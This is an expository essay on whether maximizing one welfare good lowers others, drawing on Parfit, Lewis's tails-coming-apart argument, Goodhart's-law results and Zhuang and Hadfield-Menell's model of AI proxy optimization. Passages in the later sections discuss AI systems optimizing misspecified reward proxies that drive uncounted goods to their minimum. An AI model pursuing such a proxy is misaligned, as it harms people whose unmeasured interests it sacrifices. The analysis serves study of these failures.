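# Maximizing one welfare good: does it leave the others behind or drive them down?

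## Three theories of well-being, and what it means for their goods to come apart

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is ultimately good for a person. Pleasure, friendship, knowledge, health, or getting what one wants might qualify. Money does not, because its value lies in what it buys. A *welfare good* is anything that, according to some theory of well-being, makes a life better for the person living it.

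In ordinary lives the welfare goods tend to go together. Friends, for instance, are a source of pleasure, and most people want to have them. When somebody maximizes one good, the others may keep rising with it, stop improving, or fall because they need the same hours, attention or money. Which of these happens determines how much a person would lose by maximizing the wrong good, so it matters to anyone unsure which theory of well-being is correct.

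### The three theories

The usual classification comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain, and they would maximize that balance over a whole life. They define pleasure and pain broadly, so that enjoying a novel counts as well as enjoying a meal. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, this implies that an oyster with some faint pleasure would, if it lived long enough, have a better life than a fulfilled human who lived to eighty. The best-known objection to hedonism is the American philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experiences for life without letting them know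 the experiences were unreal. Hedonists have to grant that plugging in could make a life better. Most people recoil from plugging in because they want to write a great novel, not just seem to have written one. Hedonists reply with the "paradox of hedonism", that people get more pleasure when they do not aim at it directly, since someone intent on enjoyment cannot become absorbed in a book or a game.

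Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they actually get what they want, not merely feel that they have. The quantity to maximize is fulfilled desire, with stronger desires counting for more. Theorists disagree about which desires count. Parfit imagined wanting a sick stranger to recover and never learning that he did. He found it implausible that the stranger's recovery made his own life better, so he turned to theories that count only desires about one's own life. He also distinguished "summative" theories, which add up all such desires, from "global" ones, which count only preferences about one's life as a whole or some large part of it.

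Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. Other lists add friendship, success and health. Because the list has several entries, there is no single quantity to maximize until someone assigns weights. A person who pursues one good on the list can therefore lose others that the same theory counts. Parfit ended with a composite view, on which knowledge or love without any enjoyment has no value, pleasure in many kinds of things has no value either, and what is good for people is to have goods like knowledge and love and to enjoy them.

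*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* presents a case against the threefold division and offers a more expansive classification. Hedonism could also be counted as an objective list theory with only one good on its list. The division is still adequate for this report, which uses it only to name the goods.

### A life on which the theories agree

A biology teacher sings in a choir on Thursdays with old friends. She enjoys the evenings and wants them enough to arrange her week around them, and they keep her friendships alive and teach her some music. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist would all say that the choir makes her life better, and they would agree about most of the rest of her week. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020) makes the general claim that someone "happy, successful, wise, and loved" has high well-being on every plausible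 theory. The theories agree so often because people tend to want what is worth having, are happier when they get it, and come to want what they have enjoyed.

The agreement is only approximate even in familiar conditions. Social scientists measure momentary happiness and overall life satisfaction separately. The Happier Lives Institute reports that the two measures mostly give the same results about what is good for people, but that a high income does more for life satisfaction than for mood.

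Maximizing one welfare good can also eliminate others. Parfit compared two lives. The first is fifty years of happiness, great achievement, good deeds and love, which would go extremely well on any theory. The second is indefinitely long, never bad, and always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If well-being is the sum of fulfilled desires, counted one at a time, the second life is better once it is long enough, because fifty years can hold only a finite sum. Maximizing that sum therefore means giving up the achievement and the love. Parfit took this as a reason to reject summative theories.

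### What happens to one good when another goes up

Here, A is the good that someone is trying to increase, and B is any other welfare good. *Complementarity* means having more of A makes B easier to get or keep, so B rises too. *Decoupling* means increasing A further no longer raises B, but does not lower it either. In a *trade-off*, getting more of A lowers B. The numbers in this table are invented, and the four right-hand columns give the level of B.

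| Level of A | Complementarity | Decoupling | Mild trade-off | Steep trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 30 | 18 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| 40 | 22 | 14 | 12 | 3 |

The columns are identical until A reaches 20, so someone who has seen only that range can't tell which column applies. The three terms therefore describe part of the increase in A, and two goods can support each other early and compete later. In the mild trade-off, B falls at every step after A reaches 20 but still finishes above its starting level of 10. People can therefore disagree about whether A "damaged" B because some compare B's final level with its start and others with its peak.

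Specialists in optimization, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints, sort objectives in much the same way. Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin (2015) distinguish harmonious, independent and conflicting objectives in *Analysis of objectives relationships in multiobjective problems using trade-off region maps*.

Parfit's essay describes a nearly pure case of decoupling. He imagines injecting someone with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Each morning the addict wakes with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful if it goes unmet for an hour, but the addict can always satisfy it at once. The rest of the day passes as it did before, so the addict has more fulfilled desires and the same amount of pleasure, friendship and knowledge. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that the drug is always available and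 takes almost no time. If it took up money or hours, as real drugs do, there would be a trade-off between fulfilling the desire and having the other goods.

Parfit borrows a real-life example of a trade-off between comfort and clear thought. Near his death, Freud refused pain-killing drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric.

### Slack and the Pareto frontier

Whether raising one welfare good lowers the others depends first on *slack*, the unused time or resources that could go to that good. Suppose a person has ten free hours a week, spends four on solitary amusement and four with friends, and wastes two. Let pleasure equal the square root of the hours of amusement and friendship the square root of the hours with friends, so that each extra hour adds less than the one before. Assume also, unrealistically, that time with friends gives no pleasure. Both goods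 start at 2. If the two wasted hours go to amusement, pleasure rises to about 2.45 and friendship stays at 2. Any further hours of amusement must come from time with friends, which lowers friendship.

The person has then reached the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which no good can rise without another falling. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on interactive optimization software, gives the standard definition. It starts from the set $X$ of feasible choices and the amount $z_i(x)$ of each good $i$ that a choice $x$ yields. A choice $x^*$ is efficient if no other feasible $x$ has $z_i(x) \geq z_i(x^*)$ for every good and $z_j(x) > z_j(x^*)$ for at least one. The frontier consists of the outcomes of the efficient choices.

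By definition, increasing one good on the frontier reduces another, so a trade-off there is not a new finding. Cases differ in whether increasing one good reaches the frontier at all, how much of the other goods is lost for each further gain once it does, and whether those goods end up lower than they started.

The steepness of a frontier can change a great deal along its length. In the ten-hour example, the hours spent on each good are the square of the amount gained, so the frontier is the curve $A^2 + B^2 = 10$, where A is pleasure and B is friendship. Differentiating shows that a small increase in A reduces B by $A/B$ times as much. This ratio is one with five hours on each side and three with nine hours of amusement and one of friends, and it grows without limit as the last hour with friends disappears. Going from six hours of amusement to nine adds 0.55 units of pleasure and removes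 1 unit of friendship, which is half the friendship there was at six hours. The tenth hour adds 0.16 units of pleasure and removes the remaining unit of friendship.

A good can also get the smaller share of a person's time and still end up higher than it began, if the frontier moves outward. If the same person now has twenty free hours and spends fifteen on amusement, friendship rises from its original 2 to 2.24, though an even split would have brought it to 3.16.

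Two reference points help describe how much is at stake. The *ideal point* takes every good at its highest attainable level, and the *nadir point* takes every good at its lowest level anywhere on the frontier. With ten hours, the ideal is 3.16 of both goods and the nadir is zero of both. Nobody can reach that ideal. *Multi-Objective Signal Processing Optimization* (2014), written for designers of 5G networks, calls it the "utopia point" and adds that outcomes on the frontier "can only be compared by subjective means". For well-being, we need a theory to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of being offered a highly paid job many miles from one's friends and family. A hedonist would decide by the enjoyment each choice leads to, and a global desire theorist by which life the person would prefer overall. An objective-list theorist has to weigh unlike things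 directly, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that a general theory of such weighing would ever be available, because so much depends on context.

In one limiting case, the ideal point is attainable because the same choice maximizes every good. The frontier is then a single point, and someone who maximizes one good can also have the maximum of all the others. *Algorithms for Generating Pareto Fronts of Multi-objective Integer and Mixed-Integer Programming Problems* (2019) excludes this case from problems that are "truly multi-objective".

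According to the same paper, however, a choice that is best for one objective alone is guaranteed only to be weakly efficient, meaning that no alternative improves every objective at once. Suppose amusement stops adding pleasure after nine hours. A person who looks only at pleasure has no reason either to spend the tenth hour with friends or not to, and may well waste it. Friendship then stays at 0 when it could have been 1 with no loss of pleasure, so goods can be lost through indifference as well as through competition.

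### Many people compared, or one life changed

Much of the evidence that welfare goods go together comes from comparing people, which cannot by itself show what happens to one person's other goods when that person pursues one good harder. Suppose one person has eight free hours and another has eighteen, and each divides them evenly between amusement and friends. The second person ends up with more pleasure and more friendship. A survey of people like these would find a perfect correlation between the two goods, yet for each person an extra hour of amusement means one hour less with friends. The correlation arises because people with more free time have more of both goods, and deciding to pursue more pleasure does not give a person more free time.

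The reverse confusion also occurs. Gregory Lewis's argument about extremes concerns *tail divergence*: when two qualities are correlated, the case that ranks highest on one seldom ranks highest on the other. The argument compares separate cases and doesn't involve a loss in any of them. A theorem on omitted attributes, by contrast, concerns an optimizer that moves a fixed budget toward the goods it counts, which reduces the goods it doesn't count.

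### Four questions for any case

To foresee what will happen to the other goods, one has to know four things about the case.

- What, exactly, is somebody maximizing? "Desire satisfaction" can mean a daily injection or a life one would endorse as a whole. The Happier Lives Institute cites an argument by the philosopher Michael Plant that, if only self-chosen desires count, people could maximize their well-being by wanting only trivial things, such as having hair. Such a maximum need not touch the other goods at all.
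- What is scarce? For the ten-hour person it is time, and for Freud it was a clear head. The experience machine takes up the whole of its user's remaining life, which is why the friendships and the novel go with it.
- Do the goods support one another? Drop the assumption that friends give no pleasure, and let pleasure equal the square root of the hours of amusement plus half the square root of the hours with friends. The person who cares only about pleasure now does best with eight hours of amusement and two with friends. Friendship falls from 2 to 1.41 and stops there, because pleasure itself would suffer from any further cut.
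- How far did the push go? At 20 units of A every column of the table has B at 14. At 40, B may be anywhere from 3 to 22.

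## Picking the most extreme case from a large group

One way to get an extreme amount of a good, such as pleasure, is to search a large group of people, or of possible lives, and pick the one with the most of it. Nobody's life changes, but we can predict a good deal from statistics alone about how much friendship, health or knowledge the chosen person or life will have.

### Lewis's argument

Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, gave examples of correlated qualities whose *tails*, the extreme ends of their distributions, don't contain quite the same people. Height helps in basketball, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the NBA. The tennis players with the fastest serves are very good but not the best. The highest earners tend to be clever but not the cleverest.

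One explanation is that too much of a good quality can be harmful. Great height might make a player less agile, and a player who practices only the serve might neglect the rest of the game. Lewis guessed that hidden trade-offs like these are common, but he rejected them as the general explanation. For almost any two correlated qualities, the most extreme cases of one are not the most extreme cases of the other, and it would be odd if excess caused this separately in every pair.

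Lewis's alternative explanation is that other things matter too. In his simplified model, wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent of each other. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose that ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and, by his estimate, about 500 are three above. Both groups are average in conscientiousness, so a typical member of the ten is richer than a typical member of the 500. But the larger group includes more extreme levels of conscientiousness. The most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest of the 500 is therefore richer than the richest of the ten,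 even though the model has no trade-off between intelligence and conscientiousness.

The same thing is visible on a scatter plot, where the points for two correlated qualities usually fill an ellipse. Because the ellipse has rounded ends, its rightmost point is not its highest. For normal distributions with correlation $r$, people who are $x$ standard deviations above average on one quality are, on average, $rx$ standard deviations above average on the other. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. In Lewis's example, someone at +4 on one quality can expect only +2 on the other. He calls the 0.5 an R-square that accounts for half the variance, but his numbers fit a correlation of 0.5, which accounts for a quarter.

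Lewis concluded that the charity that looks best probably isn't the very best but is still the best bet, just as it makes sense to bet on a man of 6'11" over a man of 6'4" at basketball.

### Two goods and a million people

Suppose pleasure and friendship both follow normal distributions, with a correlation of 0.8, and each is measured in standard deviations from the average. For the person with the most pleasure out of 1,000,000, the simplest formula, $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, gives an upper limit of 5.26 on expected pleasure. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a more accurate approximation of 4.85. That person's expected friendship is then $0.8 \times 4.85 = 3.88$.

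| Size of group | Pleasure of the person with most pleasure | Expected friendship of the same person | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.85 | 3.88 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.08 | 4.86 | 1.22 |

The gap widens, which is what "coming apart" means here, but friendship keeps rising too. The pick's friendship varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$. In the group of a million, the pick has about a 5% chance of having a friendship level of 4.85 or more, which is the expected level for whoever has the most. The chance that the pick has less friendship than the average person is below one in a billion.

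Searching on the wrong good makes little difference to the total in this example. Somebody who valued both goods equally would look for the highest total and find a person with about 4.6 of each, or 9.2 altogether. Searching on pleasure alone finds a person with a total of 8.7.

The correlation shrinks at the top. About 32 of the million people have pleasure above 4, and within that group the correlation with friendship is only about 0.28, because their levels of pleasure hardly differ while their levels of friendship vary almost as much as those of any people matched on pleasure. Their average friendship is still 3.4. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) proved that for normal distributions, as selection on a measure gets stricter, the correlation goes to zero and the thing one cares about keeps rising, provided that this thing varies more than the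 error in measuring it. They call this a "benign" variant of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. So a researcher who studied only the happiest people and found almost no link between happiness and friendship could not conclude that friendship had stopped rising with happiness.

### What would make friendship level off or fall back

The simplest cause is a limit on friendship. Suppose people gain 0.8 units of friendship for each unit of pleasure until friendship reaches 2.5, perhaps because nobody can keep up with more friends than that. The person with the most pleasure in a thousand would already be at the limit, and the person with the most in a billion would have no more friendship. This decoupling would happen however strong the correlation was among ordinary people.

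Friendship can also stop rising because of where extreme pleasure comes from. We can write pleasure as friendship plus a remainder that covers every other source of pleasure. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied such sums because developers train AI systems on reward signals that combine what they want with some error. Part of their analysis assumes that the two components are independent and examines what happens to the valuable one when someone selects for a very high sum.

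The answer depends on the tail of the remainder. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Formally, this means that $e^{tx}P(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$. Other distributions are light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed, and fewer than 1% of people more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. A distribution where the chance of exceeding $x$ is $1/x^3$ is heavy-tailed. In that case, about half of the people above 4 are also above 5, and 97% of those above 100 are also above 101.

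If friendship and the remainder both have the $1/x^3$ tail, a large total usually comes almost entirely from one of them. A total of 10 is then about 60 times more likely to consist of 9 and 1 than of 5 and 5. If both are instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, a total of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to consist of 5 and 5 than of 10 and 0.

If friendship is instead normal and only the remainder has the $1/x^3$ tail, starting from a minimum of 1, people with 4 units of pleasure have 1.4 units of friendship on average. People with 10 have 0.4, and people with 100 have 0.04. In a group of a million, the largest remainder is around 100, so the expected friendship of the person with the most pleasure is almost exactly average. More generally, Kwa and colleagues proved that if the remainder is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and the valuable part has a sufficiently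 lighter tail, the expected valuable part returns to its average as the threshold rises. They also proved that if the remainder's tail is lighter than any exponential and the valuable part has no upper limit, the expected valuable part rises without limit.

An exponential tail is the boundary case. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) combined an exponential remainder with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. Past a certain point, raising the threshold makes every level of the goal rarer by the same factor, so the mix of people who pass stays the same. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected goal settles at about 0.79, against an average of 0.5 for the whole group. When they used a power-law remainder instead (a tail like $1/x^3$), the expected goal rose, then fell sharply, and ended where it would have been with no selection. For power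 laws they suggest a strict, though rough, limit on how selective to be. At a correlation of 0.9, it rules out selecting a smaller share than about the top half.

These declines are differences between people. The person with 100 units of pleasure gave up no friendship to get them, and was just lucky in a way unrelated to friendship. Someone with more friendship needs less from the other goods to reach any given total. Because the goods are independent, selecting for a high total can therefore never favour people with less friendship, and the expected level of friendship among those selected cannot fall below the group's average.

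The floor disappears if large remainders occur mainly among people with little friendship. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example of this in which the goal averages 1 and cannot go below 0. In one version, the expected goal is about 0.0025 among cases that score above 20 on the measure. In an example by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the goal has no lower limit, and its expected value keeps falling as selection gets stricter. Some drug addictions might fit this pattern, if the most intense pleasures go mostly to people who have lost their friends. So would cases where the goods had to share a fixed number of hours.

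El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation with a correlation of 0.8, the same as in the million-person example. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen, and the designers' measure of the user's satisfaction underestimates this drift. Among 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one with the best measured satisfaction had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the simulation suggestive and do not offer it as evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows that a correlation of 0.8 does not by itself guarantee anything like 3.9.

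Nobody has good measurements of how heavy the tails of pleasure or friendship are. Many surveys ask for a number from 0 to 10, and such a scale cannot show a heavy tail even if there is one. The human brain and the length of a day presumably limit both goods, so any heavy tail would have to end somewhere.

### When the same person comes first on both

Heavy tails can also make the same person rank first on two goods. Suppose that pleasure and friendship share a component, such as general good fortune, that has the $1/x^3$ tail, and that each good also has independent normal variation with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation across the whole group is only about 0.43. In a group of a million, however, the most fortunate person has a shared component of roughly 100 and the runner-up has roughly 80, and individual variation of 1 or 2 rarely changes that order. The same person will therefore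 have both the most pleasure and the most friendship in well over nine groups out of ten. This happens much less often with two normal goods that have a correlation of 0.8.

Success in one field has a similar effect when it helps a person enter another. Bodybuilding titles made Arnold Schwarzenegger famous enough to get film roles, and his film career helped him become governor of California. He had also made money in property. If 100,000 places at the top of various fields were handed out at random among 8 billion people, the expected number of people with four places would be about one hundred-billionth. The calculation is weak evidence of a link between the fields, because nobody thought they were independent and it is easy to choose the four fields after seeing the man. But success in one field can help a person succeed in others. If one welfare good made the others much easier to get,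 the people with the most of it would also tend to be near the top on the others.

### Berkson's paradox

Selection can also make two goods appear to conflict when neither reduces the other. If you roll two dice many times and keep only the rolls that total ten or more, you are left with 4 and 6, 5 and 5, 6 and 4, 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 6 and 6. Among these rolls, the correlation between the dice is −0.5, because a roll with a lower number on one die is kept only if the other die is high enough to make up for it. Statisticians call this *Berkson's paradox*.

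Selecting the highest scorers can produce a negative correlation even between goods that are strongly correlated in the whole population. Suppose pleasure and friendship are normally distributed among the same million people, with a correlation of 0.8, and we select people by their total of the two. Among the top 2.3%, the correlation is about zero. Among the top 1,350 people it is −0.22, and among the top 32 it is −0.41. Those 1,350 people are on average 3.1 standard deviations above the population average on both goods. Someone who studied only them would find that those with more pleasure tended to have less friendship, and might well tell them that pleasure was reducing their friendship.

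Biographers, magazine editors and award committees all select people for being remarkable in one way or another. Patterns among the people they choose are therefore poor evidence of a trade-off.

### Scott Alexander on happiness and morality

The blogger Scott Alexander used Lewis's idea to explain disagreements about what happiness is in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018). He drew on an article on happiness research in which the happiest part of the world depended on how happiness was measured. Scandinavian countries came first when people rated their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries came first on positive emotion, and African countries on how meaningful people found their lives. Australia ranked well for its low rates of depression.

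Alexander concluded that "happiness" refers to several correlated things. People learn the word from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, but these cases don't settle which of those things counts as happiness. Two people can agree that Costa Ricans are happier than North Koreans but disagree about whether they are happier than Finns. Similarly, the theories of well-being all imply that the biology teacher's choir is good, but they differ on the experience machine.

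This is a sound use of tail divergence. Imperfectly correlated measures often have different winners, as they do in these rankings. But the rankings don't show what would happen to Finns' high ratings of their lives if Finland set out to maximize positive emotion. Alexander also reports only the top of each ranking. The ellipse would be a good picture if the countries with the most meaning came close to the top on the other measures. But if those countries came near the bottom, meaning could not be just another of several positively correlated parts of welfare.

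Alexander then extended the idea to morality. Most moral systems approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Taken to extremes, he wrote, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have everyone singing praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He came to doubt the ellipse metaphor because the person with the strongest grip still has strong arms, while the utilitarian universe is abominable by religious standards. He replaced the ellipse with a map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains, on which several lines share track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then run to opposite ends of the region.

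He was right to doubt this, because under any positive correlation between normally distributed goods, the most extreme case on one is expected to be above average on the other. A correlation close to zero, which a commenter on the post suggested in defense of the metaphor, would predict an average result. An abominable one requires a negative relationship. The train map therefore depends on a separate claim, that the link between the moral systems reverses outside the range of familiar cases, and Lewis's argument doesn't support it. That claim may still be true, for instance because matter used for rat brains can't also be used for cathedrals.

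### Guzey's reply

Alexey Guzey, in *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, objected that positive emotion and meaning are not positively correlated to begin with. He argued that the most meaningful life is a constant struggle against adversity for an important goal, so each unit of meaning gained is a unit of positive emotion lost, and the two are "perfectly negatively correlated". He quoted a start-up's chief executive who felt crushed by stress and thought about work through his Friday dates with his wife, yet drew great energy from what he was creating. He also quoted a Vietnam veteran's essay on men who both hated and loved the war.

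Guzey then added more lives to his chart, including some that were both enjoyable and meaningful, and the negative slope vanished. He took this to show that nobody can survey every way of living, and that writers choose the points that suit their story. He concluded that Alexander's reasoning was so loose that one could argue just as plausibly for the opposite pattern.

A perfect negative correlation is very hard to believe. It would mean that no one ever has more of both goods than somebody else, and Alexander's millionaire and prisoner look like a counterexample. The examples are also prone to Berkson's paradox, since people rarely publish accounts of days that were neither enjoyable nor meaningful. The chief executive describes a conflict over his own attention, which is good evidence that work can compete with a marriage in one life, but not evidence about whether people with more meaning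 generally have less positive emotion.

Guzey's point about chosen examples is stronger. It counts against Alexander's graphs, which are sketches with hand-drawn lines, and equally against Guzey's own claim of a negative correlation. Only surveys of a broad sample of people, such as those on happiness and meaning, could show which slope is right. Guzey's point does not affect Lewis, who assumed a correlation and worked out what follows from it.

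In an addendum, Guzey kept an argument that a Reddit user had persuaded him was bad. If no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another, as some people believe, then no single number can express how good a life is. Lewis's result would still hold, because we can find that the person with the most pleasure is not the person with the most friendship by ranking people on each good separately, without adding the two together.

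## A fixed budget and an optimizer that counts only some goods

Picking the happiest person out of a million doesn't change anyone's goods, but changing one life to raise its pleasure takes extra time and attention, which must be diverted from other uses.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of change for AI systems whose designers can specify only part of what they want. It begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because his food did too. The mathematics doesn't depend on who does the optimizing, so it also applies to a person who pursues pleasure and ignores everything else.

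### The model

The model represents a state of the world as a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each giving the level of one attribute, here a welfare good. The model has four other parts.

- The utility $U(s)$ measures how good the state is overall. It is continuous and rises whenever any one good rises and the others stay the same.
- The constraint $C(s) \leq 0$ limits which states are feasible. $C$ is also continuous and also rises with every good, so more of anything uses up some of a common budget. When $C(s)$ is below zero, there is slack.
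- Each good $i$ has a floor $b_i$, the lowest level it can reach.
- The proxy objective $\tilde{U}$ rises with each of the $J$ goods that it counts, where $J$ is smaller than $L$. The other goods do not affect it.

The optimizer moves the state gradually, staying within the budget, until the proxy reaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the route. The person with ten free hours fits this model, with a constraint of $A^2 + B^2 - 10 \leq 0$, floors of zero, and a proxy that counts only pleasure.

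### Why the uncounted goods end at their floors

Theorem 1 states that if the optimizer settles at some state, every uncounted good is at its floor in that state.

Suppose, for contradiction, that an optimizer counts pleasure but not friendship, and that its proxy is maximized at a state where friendship is above its floor. Since $C$ rises with friendship, lowering friendship slightly frees some of the budget. Since $C$ is continuous, the freed budget allows at least a tiny increase in pleasure. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, so the old state did not maximize the proxy, which contradicts the assumption.

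This argument does not depend on the exchange rate or on the correlation between pleasure and friendship in the population. It holds even if giving up the last friend adds only one second of amusement.

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem holds whatever the true utility $U$ is, because only the proxy has to rise with the goods it counts. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist can therefore agree that friendship will fall to its minimum but disagree about whether that is a loss in itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the end state "may not even be suboptimal", and they need further assumptions about $U$ to show harm.

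### Four goods and a budget of 100

Their example is a content recommendation platform with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The designers count only revenue and engagement.

We can read the same numbers as pleasure, health, friendship and knowledge in one life, with an optimizer that counts only pleasure and health. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give no starting values, so suppose the life starts at (2, 2, 5, 5) and all the floors are 0.

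| | Pleasure | Health | Friendship | Knowledge | Counted goods | All goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Slack runs out | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Later still | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The starting state uses 58 of the 100 units, so pleasure and health can rise without reducing the other two goods until all four reach 5. The total is then 20, the highest the budget allows. After that, the optimizer raises pleasure and health by reducing friendship and knowledge, and each further gain requires a larger loss. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the counted goods and takes 2 from the others.

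The early rise depends on the optimizer leaving friendship alone while it still has unused budget, which the model doesn't require. An optimizer that cut friendship from the start would reach the same end state, and the total might never get near 20.

The fewer goods the optimizer counts, the lower the final total. If it counts $J$ of the four goods, it ends with $\sqrt{100/J}$ of each counted good and none of the others, for a total of $10\sqrt{J}$. Someone who starts from the same point and maximizes only pleasure reaches a total of 18.78 when the slack runs out, but finishes with 10 units of pleasure and nothing else, which is below their starting total of 14.

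With two goods counted, the final total of 14.14 is slightly above the starting total. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots, the total ends below its start whichever pair the designers count. The same happens here from any start with a total above 14.14. For instance, if a life begins at (3, 3, 5, 5), its total rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.14.

### Lower floors and larger losses

The sum of squares doesn't work for floors below zero. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing friendship from 0 to −1 would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the optimizer would stop at 0 however low the floor was. Neth uses powers of two, which always increase with the exponent. Suppose that $2^{s_1} + 2^{s_2} + 2^{s_3} + 2^{s_4}$ may be at most 128. The best state is still 5 of everything, and (2, 2, 5, 5) still leaves slack. The table shows where an optimizer that counts only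 pleasure and health ends up when friendship and knowledge share a given floor.

| Floor | Pleasure and health, each | Total of all four goods |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.58 | 19.17 |
| 2 | 5.91 | 15.81 |
| 0 | 5.98 | 11.95 |
| −5 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| −20 | 6.00 | −28.00 |

Pleasure and health can't total more than 12, while friendship and knowledge fall as far as their floors allow. Lowering both floors from 0 to −20 adds about 0.05 to the total for pleasure and health and takes 40 from the total for friendship and knowledge.

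Theorem 2 is the general form of this result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call optimization *u-costly* if it is certain to bring utility down to $u$ or below in the long run. If the set of states that are within the budget and have a utility of at least $u$ is *compact* for every $u$, then for any $u$, any proxy that leaves out a good, and any omitted good $k$, there is a level $B$ such that optimization is u-costly whenever the floor for $k$ is below $B$. The converse also holds. Compact here means closed and bounded, so the set includes its own edge and doesn't go on forever in any direction. States far enough out in any direction either exceed the budget or have a utility below $u$. In the example, no good can rise above 7, so a total of at least $u$ means that every good is at least $u - 21$.

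The proof extends the earlier one. By compactness, some state has the highest proxy value among the affordable states with a utility of at least $u$. If friendship's floor is low enough, the optimizer can trade a little more friendship in that state for pleasure, which raises the proxy further. The new state has a higher proxy value than any affordable state with a utility of at least $u$, so the optimizer ends up at a state with a utility below $u$.

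Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask what kinds of utility and cost have this property. They define the *sensitivity* of good $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the utility gained per unit of budget spent on that good. Compactness is guaranteed if utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms, one for each good, if the cost of a further unit never drops below some positive minimum, and if the sensitivity of every good never rises as the good increases and shrinks toward zero. The last condition combines two familiar kinds of diminishing returns: further units of a good may be worth less, or they may cost more.

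Constant returns give a different result. In one of Neth's examples, two goods satisfy $x + y \leq 5$, the utility is $x + 2y$, and the optimizer counts only $y$. Replacing a unit of $x$ with a unit of $y$ adds 1 to utility, so utility rises until no $x$ is left. The proxy and utility therefore rise together, even though the goods trade off against each other. An optimizer that counted only $x$ would lower utility by 1 for each unit of $y$ it replaced with $x$.

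The theorem does not specify the floors of real goods. The floor for friendship is plausibly having no friends. Pain can be far worse than the absence of pleasure, so an optimizer that ignored pain could do much more damage than one that ignored friendship.

### When the total ends below where it began

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It guarantees a loss only if the floors are low enough, and they may not be. In his example, happiness and beauty satisfy $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$, with floors of zero, and the optimizer counts only happiness. Happiness and beauty end up totalling about 4.25, which is a loss for a world that starts at (3, 3) and a gain for one that starts at (2, 2).

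Compactness also rules out any utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never fall below some level, then every state within the budget is at or above that level, and those states extend downward without limit. Neth replaces the total $x + y$ with an S-shaped function of it that stays between 0 and 1. This changes neither the ranking of states nor the optimizer's behavior, but compactness fails. He argues that a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

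He proposes two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best feasible state has some uncounted good above its floor. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy then always misses the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some uncounted good is above its floor at the start and every feasible state with that good at its floor is worse than the start. Maximizing the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing.

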